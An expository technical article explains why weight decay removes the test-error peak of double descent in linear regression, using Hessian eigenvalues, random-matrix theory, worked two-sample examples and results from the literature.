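# Why weight decay removes the test-error peak at the interpolation threshold

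## Least squares, weight decay and the double-descent curve

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers, and training it means choosing the weights. In double descent, a model's error on new cases falls as the model grows, climbs to a peak at roughly the size where the model can just reproduce its training data, and then falls again. Weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step, lowers that peak and can remove it. Linear regression is useful for studying this effect because its errors have exact formulas. Its expected error at the peak is infinite without weight decay but finite with any positive amount.

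### Samples, labels and errors

Start with n training samples. Each has d input numbers, which together form a vector x, and a label y, the number to predict. The usual model for studying the peak, which Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, also adopts, assumes that labels come from a true weight vector w* plus noise:

y = x·w* + ε

Here x·w* means "multiply each input by its true weight and add up", and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Whoever fits the model has the inputs and the labels, and has neither w* nor the errors. Stack the n input vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns, and the labels in a column y. For any candidate weights w, the column Xw holds the model's n predictions, and the training loss is

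L(w) = (1/2n)|Xw − y|²

where |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v, its squared length. The training loss is therefore half the average squared miss on the training samples. (The half only serves to cancel a 2 later on.)

Test error is the average squared error on fresh samples. Even the true weights w* have a test error of σ², because of the noise ε. The excess risk is the test error above σ². If the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance one (isotropic with unit variance), the excess risk of fitted weights ŵ is |ŵ − w*|², their squared distance from the true weights. Setting every weight to zero gives an excess risk of r² = |w*|², so a fit with a higher excess risk is worse than no fit at all.

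If we hold the training inputs fixed, redraw the label noise many times and refit each time, the fitted weights scatter around an average. Bias is the excess risk of that average fit, variance is the extra risk that the scatter adds, and the two sum to the expected excess risk. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses these definitions. Nakkiran also redraws the inputs, which moves some of the bias into the variance without changing the total.

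### The shape of the loss

With a single weight, the training loss is a parabola in w. Expanding the squares gives a w² coefficient equal to the sum of the squared inputs divided by 2n. The labels appear only in the other two terms, so changing them can move the parabola sideways and up or down but can't change its curvature.

The same holds with d weights, where the loss is a bowl over a d-dimensional space and can curve differently in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records all of these curvatures at once. For least squares it is

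S = XᵀX/n

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped. The entry in row j and column k of S is the average, over the training samples, of input j times input k. There is no y in it. Label noise moves the bottom of the bowl and has no effect on the bowl's shape, a fact on which the whole explanation of the peak rests.

Every such bowl has d perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of S, along which it is a parabola. The curvature along each one is its eigenvalue s_i, so the bowl is steep where s_i is large and nearly flat where it is small. For two samples with inputs (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalue 1.805 in the direction where both weights rise equally, and 0.005 in the direction where one rises as the other falls by the same amount. Moving one unit away from the minimum raises the loss by about 0.9 in the first direction and by 0.0025 in the second. The second direction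 is nearly flat because the two inputs are nearly equal within each sample, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes any prediction. The training data therefore barely constrain the difference between the weights.

### Fitting every label exactly

Fitting the training data perfectly means solving Xw = y, a system of n equations in d unknowns. When d < n, there is generally no solution, and least squares finds the closest fit. When d = n, there is exactly one solution, provided the samples are in general position (no sample's inputs are a linear combination of the others'). Under the same condition, there are infinitely many solutions when d > n. The interpolation threshold is the point where a model first becomes able to fit every training label. For linear regression with samples in general position, this is d = n, or γ = 1, where γ = d/n.

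Past the threshold, at least d − n eigenvalues of S are exactly zero. The bowl has become a trough with a level floor, and every point on the floor fits the data perfectly. Which point does training pick? Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient g, the vector of slopes of the loss:

w ← w − ηg

where η is the learning rate. For least squares, g is always a combination of the training input vectors. Weights that start at zero therefore never pick up any component perpendicular to all the training inputs, and the only solution without such a component is the shortest one. Suppose the training set is a single sample with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (5, 0) fit it, and so do (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero can move only along the line through (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2), which is the shorter of the pair and indeed the shortest of all.

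This is the minimum-norm solution, the smallest weight vector among those that fit the training data best. Hastie and colleagues prove that gradient descent from zero converges to it if the learning rate is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of S. Below the threshold, the best fit is unique, so the minimum-norm solution is ordinary least squares and the same definition applies on both sides.

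### Weight decay is ridge regression

Weight decay adds a second term to the update, one that pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Ridge regression is an older-looking idea from statistics: leave the algorithm alone and add a penalty on large weights to the loss, giving (1/2n)|Xw − y|² + (λ/2)|w|². Under plain gradient descent they are the same thing. The slope of the penalty is λw, so a gradient step on the penalised loss is

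w ← w − η(g + λw)

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

and the second line shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction ηλ before taking the usual step. The fraction depends on the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the original 1988 form of weight decay with its own shrinkage per step, and the matching ridge strength is that shrinkage divided by η. Shrinking by one part in ten thousand per step at a learning rate of 0.1 thus corresponds to λ = 0.001.

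The equivalence between weight decay and an L2 penalty holds for fewer optimisers than common usage suggests. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and this also rescales the penalty's contribution, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no choice of λ makes the two procedures match under Adam. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also lists gradient descent with momentum as an exception. These exceptions don't affect linear regression under plain gradient descent, but they matter for neural networks, which are often trained with Adam or its relatives.

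The minimum of the penalised loss has a closed form. Setting its slope to zero gives

(S + λI)ŵ = Xᵀy/n

where I is the identity matrix. For any positive λ this has exactly one solution, even when d exceeds n, because the penalty tilts the level floor of the trough towards the origin. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, described this in terms of a valley in the error surface, from which an infinitesimal weight decay selects the point of smallest norm. Authors scale λ differently, which invites mistakes: Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, sum the squared errors where the loss above averages them, so their λ is n times as large for the same amount of decay.

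### Two routes across the threshold

The ratio γ passes through 1 if the model grows while the data stay fixed, and also if the data grow while the model stays fixed. The test error peaks in both cases.

For the first route, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the expected test error exactly for Gaussian inputs. In one of their examples the label depends on 100 features, there are 40 training samples, r² is 1 and σ² is 0.04. The model uses d of the features, chosen at random, and takes the minimum-norm fit with no weight decay. Their formula gives these values:

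| Features in the model (d) | Expected test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39, 40 or 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The infinite test error is an average over training sets. Any one training set gives a finite error with probability one, but rare training sets give errors so large that the average diverges. Features missing from the model still influence the labels, and they act as random error in the fit. At d = 40, the 60 missing features contribute fifteen times as much of this effective noise as ε does.

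The table shows only one descent. When features enter in random order, the error rises from the start, and the best model below the threshold is the one with no features. The first descent appears if the most useful features enter first. With squared true weights that fall off as 1/j² and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives an error that falls from 1.04 to about 0.12 at 14 features, then rises to infinity at 39. Past the threshold, the error falls to about 0.44 at 53 features and rises again to 0.67 at 100. In this case the lowest error past the threshold is higher than the lowest error before it, so double descent alone doesn't show that bigger models are better.

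The second route is more surprising because it means that extra data can hurt. Nakkiran takes d = 1000, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1, and adds samples one at a time. By his approximate formula, the excess risk is 1 with no data, about 0.19 with 900 samples, and about 1 again with 990. It diverges at n = 1000 and falls to about 0.1 by n = 1100. Up to the threshold, each new sample reveals one more direction of w*, which lowers the bias, but the variance from the label noise grows, slowly at first and then without limit.

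Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that double descent does not contradict the bias–variance decomposition, which is an identity and always holds. Variance shrinks again past the interpolation threshold, contrary to the textbook expectation that it keeps growing as parameters are added.

### Where the curve came from

The name "double descent" dates from 2018, when Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (published in a journal in 2019). They showed it for random-feature models, small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. They wanted to reconcile the textbook U-shaped error curve with the practice of training very large models until they fit the data perfectly.

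*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers found it in experiments with minimum-norm regression on artificial data as the number of samples varied. Opper and colleagues supplied a first theoretical result in 1990, and Duin showed curves against the number of features on real data in 2000. Nakkiran and colleagues add that Le Cun and co-workers had already analysed the effect of sample size in 1991 through the eigenvalues of the input covariance, an explanation that still holds. Loog and colleagues also note that the linear support vector machine, a classifier with a different loss, showed no peak in the early experiments, so the peak depends on the fitting method as well as the parameter count.

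Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why so few people noticed the peak. They include that classical statistics usually worked with a small fixed set of features, and that richer methods almost always came with some form of regularisation, which masks the peak. Vallet's group had already reported in 1989 that regularisation helps. In one set of experiments in the 2018 paper's appendix, on images of house numbers, Belkin and colleagues added a ridge penalty of 0.000004 purely to keep the computation stable near the threshold. This stopped the numbers from blowing up but did not remove the peak.

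A penalty far too weak to flatten the test-error curve can therefore still lower its peak substantially. The effect is sharper in the exact theory, where the expected error at d = n is infinite without a penalty but finite for every positive λ, including values that change each training step by less than one part in a million. The penalty changes neither the noise in the labels nor the number of parameters, which still equals the number of samples.

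## How a small Hessian eigenvalue turns label noise into test error

Without weight decay, label noise moves the fitted weights away from the true ones, and it moves them farther in directions where the loss has less curvature. The shift can be very large in a nearly flat direction.

### The error along one direction

With λ = 0, the equation for the fitted weights is Sŵ = Xᵀy/n. Put y = Xw* + ε into it, subtract Sw* from both sides, and what remains is

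S(ŵ − w*) = Xᵀε/n

The right-hand side is the push that the label errors give to the weights, measured at the true weights. Now take one eigenvector v_i of length one, with a positive eigenvalue s_i, and write e_i for the part of the weight error ŵ − w* that lies along it. Along this direction the equation reduces to ordinary numbers:

s_i e_i = (Xv_i)·ε/n

The column Xv_i records how far each training sample extends along v_i, and its squared length is n s_i. Since the label errors are independent with variance σ², the product (Xv_i)·ε has variance σ²n s_i, and the push has variance σ²s_i/n. Dividing the push by s_i gives the error, so

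variance of e_i = σ²/(n s_i)

Label noise pushes the weights less along flat directions, because the samples extend less far along them. But this push shrinks only as the square root of s_i, while the curvature that opposes it shrinks in proportion to s_i. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, the push along its direction is typically 10 times weaker and the resulting error 10 times larger.

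The errors e_i average to zero over the label noise, so they contribute only variance. For isotropic inputs with unit variance, the excess risk is the squared distance |ŵ − w*|², and the variance is therefore the sum

(σ²/n) × (sum of 1/s_i over the positive eigenvalues)

When n is at least d and no eigenvalue is zero, this is the whole excess risk. For other inputs, Hastie and colleagues give a version in which each term is also multiplied by the variance of new inputs along v_i.

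If every eigenvalue were 1, the sum would be σ²γ, which equals σ² at the threshold. For isotropic inputs with unit variance, the eigenvalues average 1 in expectation for any γ, but the sum depends on their reciprocals, so one small eigenvalue can make it much larger. For example, the eigenvalues 1.999 and 0.001 average 1, but their reciprocals add up to about 1000, compared with 2 if both eigenvalues were 1.

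### Two samples worked by hand

Suppose two training samples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the true weights are (1, 1). The correct labels are then 2 and 2.1. If noise raises the second label by 0.1 to 2.2, the only weights that fit both labels exactly are (0, 2). Each weight is off by 1, so the squared weight error is 2, the same as if both weights were zero.

The samples differ only by 0.1 in their second input, and only this small difference makes it possible to tell the two weights apart. The correct labels also differ by 0.1, which implies a second weight of 1. The wrong label doubles the label difference to 0.2, so the second weight doubles to 2, and the first has to fall to 0 to keep the sum right.

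The Hessian of this data set has eigenvalues of about 2.104 and 0.0012:

| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector | (0.69, 0.72) | (−0.72, 0.69) |
| Eigenvalue | 2.104 | 0.0012 |
| Push from the wrong label | 0.0743 | 0.0017 |
| Error in the weights | 0.035 | 1.414 |
| Squared error | 0.0012 | 1.9988 |
| Training loss saved by fitting the noise | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |

The flat direction accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared error. The push along it is 44 times weaker than along the steep direction, but the curvature is 1,770 times smaller, so the error along it is 40 times larger.

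The last row of the table shows why we can't detect this problem from the training loss. Moving from the true weights to the exact fit lowers the training loss by 0.0025, and the two directions contribute almost equally to that reduction. In general, a displacement e_i along direction i changes the loss by s_i e_i²/2. The eigenvalue s_i cancels in the expected value, so fitting the noise lowers the training loss by an expected σ²/2n in every direction, but it adds σ²/(n s_i) to the test error along direction i.

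### Exactly zero is harmless, nearly zero is not

At n = d, the Hessian S is invertible with probability one if the inputs are random draws from a continuous distribution. X is then a square matrix whose determinant is a polynomial in its entries, and random entries almost never make that polynomial zero. S is singular (has no inverse) at every d above n, where the test error comes back down. The peak at n = d is therefore not caused by dividing by a zero eigenvalue.

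Zero eigenvalues don't turn label noise into test error. If s_i = 0, then Xv_i = 0, meaning that no training sample has a component along v_i. The equation for e_i becomes 0 = 0, so label noise can't affect that direction. The minimum-norm solution has zero weight along v_i, so its error there is whatever the true weights had in that direction. This error is bias, and over all such directions together it can't exceed r². For Gaussian isotropic inputs with d above n, Hastie and colleagues show that it averages r²(1 − n/d).

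Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions a frozen subspace, because gradient descent leaves the weights along them at their starting values. The starting weights therefore affect the test error, but only by a finite amount. In the noiseless model from Krogh and Hertz's *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, starting from random weights as large as the true ones doubles the error from the frozen directions, compared with starting from zero.

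In the two-sample example, the squared error changes abruptly when the small eigenvalue reaches zero. If the second sample's inputs move from (1, 1.1) to (1, 1.001) and the labelling mistake stays at 0.1, the exact fit becomes (−99, 101), with a squared error of 20,000. If the inputs move to (1, 1), the two samples coincide, the small eigenvalue is exactly zero, and the labels 2 and 2.1 contradict each other. Least squares then predicts 2.05 for both, and the smallest weights that give this prediction are (1.025, 1.025). The squared error drops to 0.00125, partly because the true weights (1, 1) happen to have no component along the lost direction. If the true weights were (2, 0), the correct labels and the fit would not change, but the squared error would be about 2, which is nearly all bias and still far below 20,000.

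*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes the two kinds of eigenvalue in a larger experiment, which adds redundant features to a linear regression. Each redundant feature is a linear combination of existing features and adds a zero eigenvalue. With one redundant feature for each original one, at least half of the eigenvalues are zero all along the curve, yet the peak moves later, from n features to 2n, where the number of independent features reaches n. In the same set of experiments without redundancy, the smallest eigenvalue comes close to zero at the peak.

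In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta (2020) simulated linear regression and compared the spread of the training inputs with that of fresh inputs along the eigenvector with the smallest positive eigenvalue. Of the directions the training data cover, this is the one they cover most thinly. The ratio of training spread to fresh spread was 0.7 with fewer features than samples, 0.006 when the two were equal, and 1.9 with more features than samples. For unit-variance inputs, the square of this ratio is the eigenvalue. Dividing the noise term σ²/n by it multiplies that term by roughly 2 below the threshold, 28,000 at the threshold, and 0.3 beyond it. Past the threshold, the training inputs vary widely along every direction they cover.

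### What a peak needs

The weight error matters only if it reaches a prediction. For a fresh input x, the prediction error due to label noise is the sum over directions of

(x·v_i) × (u_i·ε) / √(n s_i)

where u_i is the column Xv_i rescaled to length one. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, build their explanation of the peak on this formula (written with the singular values of X, which are the quantities √(n s_i)). Because the three factors multiply, a large error requires all of them:

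- a small positive eigenvalue s_i;
- label errors that project onto u_i, the pattern in which the samples extend along the flat direction;
- test inputs that vary along v_i.

The two-sample example shows that label errors of the same size can affect the fit differently depending on their pattern. For the flat direction, u_i is close to the second label error minus the first. If both labels are too high by 0.1, the errors nearly cancel and the fit is (1.1, 1), with a squared error of 0.01. If the first is too low by 0.1 and the second too high by 0.1, the fit is (−1.1, 3), with a squared error of 8.41. The average of the two squared errors is 4.21, exactly as the variance formula gives for σ = 0.1.

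Test error depends just as much on the test inputs. The fit (0, 2) predicts 2.1 for the input (1, 1.05), where the true value is 2.05, so its error is small on data resembling the training set. For the input (1, −1), it predicts −2, but the true value is 0.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the three conditions by removing them one at a time. They used a synthetic data set and three real ones, on California house prices, diabetes and life expectancy, kept the features fixed and varied the number of training samples. Ordinary linear regression showed a sharp spike in test error at n = d on all four. They then reran the fits with one change each:

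- To remove small eigenvalues, they set every singular value of X below a cutoff to exactly zero, and tried several cutoffs.
- To remove test variation along the flat directions, they projected the test inputs onto the leading eigenvectors.
- To remove label error, they fitted a linear model to the whole data set, replaced all the labels with its predictions, and started again.

The original report was that each change prevented the peak on every data set. Later versions make a weaker claim. In *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues write that each change "partially or wholly prevents the divergence". This fits the theory better, because a cutoff that is too low leaves some harmful eigenvalues in place. *Double descent in quantum kernel methods* (2025) describes the same dependence for linear models fitted to features from a quantum system, with a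 more pronounced peak at lower cutoffs.

The formula is an algebraic identity, so setting a factor to zero has to remove its contribution. We can't tell from the algebra whether real data have all three factors at a harmful size, or whether anything else contributes to the spike. The experiments on real data sets settle both questions for linear regression. The change to the singular values is also informative because it leaves the labels, the test inputs and the nominal parameter count unchanged. It sets tiny eigenvalues to zero, which is the step from (1, 1.001) to (1, 1) in the example and introduces some bias.

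*Double Descent Demystified*, the later ICLR Blogposts version of the work, also tests the opposite manipulation by shifting the training errors towards the pattern u_i that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue. The fitted model's training loss didn't change, but its test loss rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

### Data without noise, and signal that acts like noise

If the labels contain no errors and the true relationship is linear in the model's features, then ε = 0 and the error e_i is zero along every direction with a positive eigenvalue, however small. In the two-sample example, fitting the labels 2 and 2.1 recovers the weights (1, 1) exactly. With σ = 0, the limiting excess risk in Hastie and colleagues' theory is zero for γ below 1 and r²(1 − 1/γ) above it, so it rises continuously from zero at the threshold, with no peak.

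Krogh and Hertz had already worked out this noiseless case for gradient descent, where small eigenvalues still slow training. Near the threshold, the time needed to converge grows as one over the smallest positive eigenvalue, and exactly at the threshold the error falls only as one over the square root of the training time. They then added random noise to the weight updates rather than to the labels. This noise contributed an error term proportional to the sum of the reciprocal eigenvalues, so the error diverged as n came down towards d, as it does with label noise.

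Data with perfectly accurate labels can still produce a peak if the model can't represent the true relationship. Each label is the best linear prediction plus a remainder. The derivation above relies on ε being random only when it takes the variance, so any remainder is divided by s_i in the same way. ICLR Blogposts lists three sources of this remainder: noise, a true relationship of the wrong form for the model, and missing features. Missing features caused most of the peak in Belkin and colleagues' table. In Hastie and colleagues' analysis of independent isotropic features, missing features act exactly like extra label noise, increasing the variance from σ² to σ² plus the squared length of the missing weights.

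A nonlinear relationship between inputs and labels affects test error much as label noise does. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and isotropic with unit variance, r² = 1, and the labels are h + ½(h² − 1) with no noise, where h = x·w*. The quadratic part has variance ½ and is uncorrelated with every input, so no linear model can capture any of it. Rocks and Mehta find that in large systems the variance of such a part adds to σ² in the test-error formula. The expected test error below the threshold is then ½/(1 − γ), which is 2.5 at γ = 0.8 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Predicting zero for every input would give 1.5.

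Unlike label noise, the quadratic part is a fixed function of the inputs, so its contribution to the fit wouldn't change if the label noise were redrawn with the training inputs held fixed. The amplified error would then count as bias. Rocks and Mehta also redraw the inputs, so the same error counts as variance. Their finding that the variance diverges while the bias stays finite depends on that choice, but the total test error doesn't.

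A model that receives only random linear combinations of the inputs has a test-error peak even when the labels are noiseless and linear in the inputs. Rocks and Mehta (2022) analyse this model in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*. With four times as many inputs as samples, and 90% as many combinations as samples, their formula gives an expected test error of 7.75 times the variance of the labels. The small eigenvalues amplify the part of the signal that the combinations miss. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) likewise attributes the noiseless peak to directions in the training data that the model's features cannot express.

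This resolves a puzzle about small neural networks. Henighan and co-workers at Anthropic trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. They found a peak in test error and noted that there was no label noise, since the input and the target were identical. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the peak doesn't require randomness, only some part of the target that the best model of its kind can't explain. A network that compresses its input with some loss always leaves such a part.

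## Why eigenvalues crowd near zero when samples equal parameters

Small eigenvalues come from randomness in the inputs, and having as many samples as parameters isn't enough to produce them. For example, two samples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a Hessian whose eigenvalues are both ½, and label noise does little harm there. When the inputs are random and d is close to n, some combination of the features nearly cancels on every training sample, so the data barely constrain that combination's weight. Small nonzero eigenvalues are very rare when d is well below or well above n.

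### Columns that nearly depend on each other

Each column of X lists one feature's values on the n samples, so it is a vector in n-dimensional space. Suppose n = 100 and all the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Any two columns are then almost perpendicular, which *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2025) notes is true of high-dimensional random vectors in general. But 99 columns together span 99 of the 100 dimensions, so the hundredth can differ from combinations of the others in only one direction. Its length is about 10, and its component in that direction is about the size of a single entry, so the other 99 columns reproduce about 99% of its squared length.

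For other sizes, d − 1 columns leave n − d + 1 directions free. The remaining column's squared length averages n, and its squared distance from the span of the others (the set of all their combinations) averages n − d + 1. With 100 features, the part that the other features can't reproduce accounts for about half of the column's squared length at n = 200, a tenth at n = 110 and a hundredth at n = 100.

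*Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010) uses this picture to estimate the smallest singular value of X. For a unit vector v, Xv is the sum of the columns of X weighted by the entries of v. All the terms except column k's lie in the span of the other columns, so |Xv| is at least |v_k| times the distance from column k to that span. At n = d this distance is of order 1. If v is spread evenly over all n features, its entries are about 1/√n, which allows |Xv| to be as small as about 1/√n. A matching upper bound shows that the smallest singular value is of this size. The smallest eigenvalue of S is the square of that value divided by n, so it is of order 1/n².

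|Xv| stays of order √n for every direction v that involves only a small share of the features. The directions with near-zero eigenvalues therefore mix a large share of the features, and looking for pairs of similar features would not reveal them.

Numerical analysts describe the same effect through the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest positive one. It bounds how many times larger the relative error in the solution can be than the relative error in the labels. In *Double descent in the condition number*, Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019) plot it for random matrices and find a peak at d = n, which they call "known but surprisingly little quoted".

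### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, describes where all the eigenvalues lie. Let the entries of X be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and let n and d grow while d/n approaches γ. The eigenvalues of S then settle into a fixed distribution with density

√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs)

between the edges s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)². If γ exceeds 1, a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because n samples can cover at most n of the d directions. Provided that extreme inputs are rare enough, no other feature of the input distribution matters.

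| γ | Share exactly zero | Range of the other eigenvalues | Average of 1/s over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 0.086 to 2.91 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 0 to 4 | infinite |
| 2 | half | 0.17 to 5.83 | 1 |

The law also applies to matrices that are not very large. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, calculated this spectrum for the Hessian of a single linear neuron, which is the same as linear regression. In their conference paper on the same work, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, they compared it with simulations that used 200 inputs of ±1 and either 0.6 or 4 samples per parameter. The simulated eigenvalues matched the predicted curve well and stayed within its edges.

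At γ = 1, the density simplifies to √(4/s − 1)/(2π), which behaves like 1/(π√s) near zero. The share of eigenvalues below a small value t is then about 2√t/π, so about 6% lie below 0.01 and 0.6% below 0.0001. At γ = 1/2, the law puts none below 0.086. Small eigenvalues are a minority even at the threshold, but the variance depends on 1/s, which grows faster than the share of eigenvalues below s shrinks. The integral of 1/s against the density, from a small cutoff δ upwards, is about 2/(π√δ), which grows without bound as δ goes to zero.

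### The excess risk on both sides of the threshold

Since label noise adds σ²/(n s_i) along each direction with a positive eigenvalue, the law determines the total variance for isotropic inputs. Below the threshold there are d such terms, and they sum to σ²γ times the average of 1/s. To find this average, let m(z) be the average of 1/(s − z) over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Liao and Mahoney give the equation that it satisfies:

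γz m² − (1 − γ − z)m + 1 = 0

Setting z = 0 gives (1 − γ)m = 1, so the average of 1/s is 1/(1 − γ) and the variance is σ²γ/(1 − γ).

Above the threshold, S has n positive eigenvalues, which are γ times the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d. This is a random matrix of the same kind with the roles of n and d swapped, so its ratio is 1/γ, and the result just derived applies to it. The average of 1/s over the positive eigenvalues of S comes out as 1/(γ − 1), and the variance as σ²/(γ − 1). The directions that no sample covers add the bias r²(1 − 1/γ). Hastie and colleagues prove that the excess risk converges to these values:

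- for γ < 1, σ²γ/(1 − γ)
- for γ > 1, r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

Both expressions grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

The column picture also gives exact averages for Gaussian inputs at any finite n and d. Least squares estimates the weight of feature k from the part of column k that the other columns can't reproduce. The variance of that estimate is σ² divided by the squared length of this part, which is the squared distance from column k to the span of the others. This squared distance is a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard normal variables. The reciprocal of a sum of m such squares has mean 1/(m − 2) if m is at least 3, and an infinite mean if m is 1 or 2. Summing the variances of the d estimates gives an average total variance of σ²d/(n − d − 1).

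Past the threshold the same argument works with samples in place of features. Changing one label while keeping the fit to the others exact means moving the weights along the part of that sample's inputs which the other samples lack. The shorter this part, the longer the move. Its squared length is a sum of d − n + 1 squares, which gives a variance of σ²n/(d − n − 1). Belkin and colleagues prove the complete result, which for a model containing all the relevant features is

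- n ≥ d + 2: excess risk σ²d/(n − d − 1)
- n and d differ by at most one: infinite
- d ≥ n + 2: excess risk r²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

Breiman and Freedman had already worked out the case below the threshold in 1983. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, found a technical problem in the proof for the infinite cases and gave another proof of the same result.

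With 100 parameters, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the formulas give:

| Samples (n) | γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Large-size formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.204 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 0.91 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.200 |

A model trained on 110 samples has about three times the excess risk of one trained on 50. Setting every weight to zero would give an excess risk of 1, and least squares does worse than that for every n from 80 to 120. The peak is therefore wide enough to matter even when n does not equal d.

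Holzmüller shows that, without regularisation, a better choice of features can do little to avoid the peak. For any input distribution whose training matrices always have full rank, and any labels whose noise variance is at least σ² everywhere, the expected error from label noise is at least σ²d/(n + 1 − d) below the threshold and σ²n/(d + 1 − n) above it. For isotropic inputs above the threshold, this follows from applying the rule that the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average to a squared distance that averages d − n + 1. At n = d both bounds equal σ²n, which in the example is 20, or twenty times the risk of predicting zero for every input. The bounds are nearly exact far from the threshold but probably underestimate the height of the peak.

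### An infinite average and a typical training set

The infinite average at n = d comes from rare training sets, and the distribution of the smallest eigenvalue shows how often they occur and how much error they add. For a square Gaussian X, Edelman found that the probability of n²s_min being below t approaches

1 − exp(−t/2 − √t)

as n grows, where s_min is the smallest eigenvalue of S. The median of n²s_min is about 0.30. With n = d = 100, half of all training sets therefore have an eigenvalue below 0.00003. With σ² = 0.2, that eigenvalue alone adds at least 67 to the excess risk, averaged over the label noise. One training set in ten gets at least 2,000 from it, and one in a hundred at least 200,000.

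So each time the training sets become ten times rarer, the error becomes a hundred times larger. Each rarer group therefore contributes about ten times as much to the average as the one before it, and the sum diverges. One extra sample isn't enough to make the average finite. At n = d + 1 the squared distance is a sum of two squares, and the error grows only tenfold for each tenfold drop in probability. Every group then contributes about equally, so the sum still diverges, though much more slowly. At n = d + 2 the sum converges, and the expected excess risk in the example is 20.

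The typical error at the threshold is finite, but it grows with the size of the problem. The smallest eigenvalue is of order 1/n², so its contribution σ²/(n s_min) is of order σ²n, and the next few eigenvalues contribute amounts of the same order. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 parameters, the smallest eigenvalue contributes at least 670 for half of all training sets, ten times the corresponding figure for 100 samples and 100 parameters. This growth is consistent with the large-size formula, which gives infinity at γ = 1 without averaging over rare training sets.

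Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, prove that Edelman's limit holds for almost any distribution of independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, as long as enough of its moments are finite. In their simulations of matrices of size 100, the curves for Gaussian entries and ±1 entries were indistinguishable. The average error, however, is not infinite for all of these distributions. If every input is +1 or −1, there are only finitely many possible training matrices, each with a finite minimum-norm error, so the average is finite. The typical error is still the same as for Gaussian inputs. The infinity in the formula depends on how the inputs behave in extremely rare cases, so growth in proportion to n describes the peak better.

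Near the threshold, the height of a simulated test-error peak depends on how many training sets the experimenter averaged over and whether any of them happened to give a very large error. In a simulation with 30 parameters, Holzmüller left the estimates for 28 to 32 samples out of the plot because they varied too much.

### Why the error comes down again

Beyond the threshold, the lower edge of the nonzero spectrum, (1 − √γ)², moves away from zero again, which produces the second descent. Near the threshold, the edge rises slowly, roughly as (1 − γ)²/4. With 100 parameters, it is 0.003 at 90 samples and 0.17 at 50. The remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero and add no variance.

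The gap closes and reopens in individual training sets too, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Suppose we keep the samples fixed and add features one at a time. As long as d is below n, a new feature can't raise the smallest eigenvalue of S, by Cauchy's interlacing theorem. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) uses this theorem to show that the condition number rises until d reaches n. Once d is at least n and the samples are in general position, the positive eigenvalues of S are the eigenvalues of the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ/n. A new feature with column c adds ccᵀ/n to that matrix, which can't lower any of its eigenvalues. The smallest positive eigenvalue of S is therefore lowest at d = n.

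Hastie and colleagues explain the falling variance by the length of the fitted weight vector. With more columns, smaller weights can fit the same labels because the fit is spread over more features. In the large-size limit, the squared length of the fitted weights is r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it, so it diverges at the same point as the risk. In the running example, the true weights have squared length 1, while the fitted weights have squared length 3.0 at n = 110 and 0.7 at n = 50.

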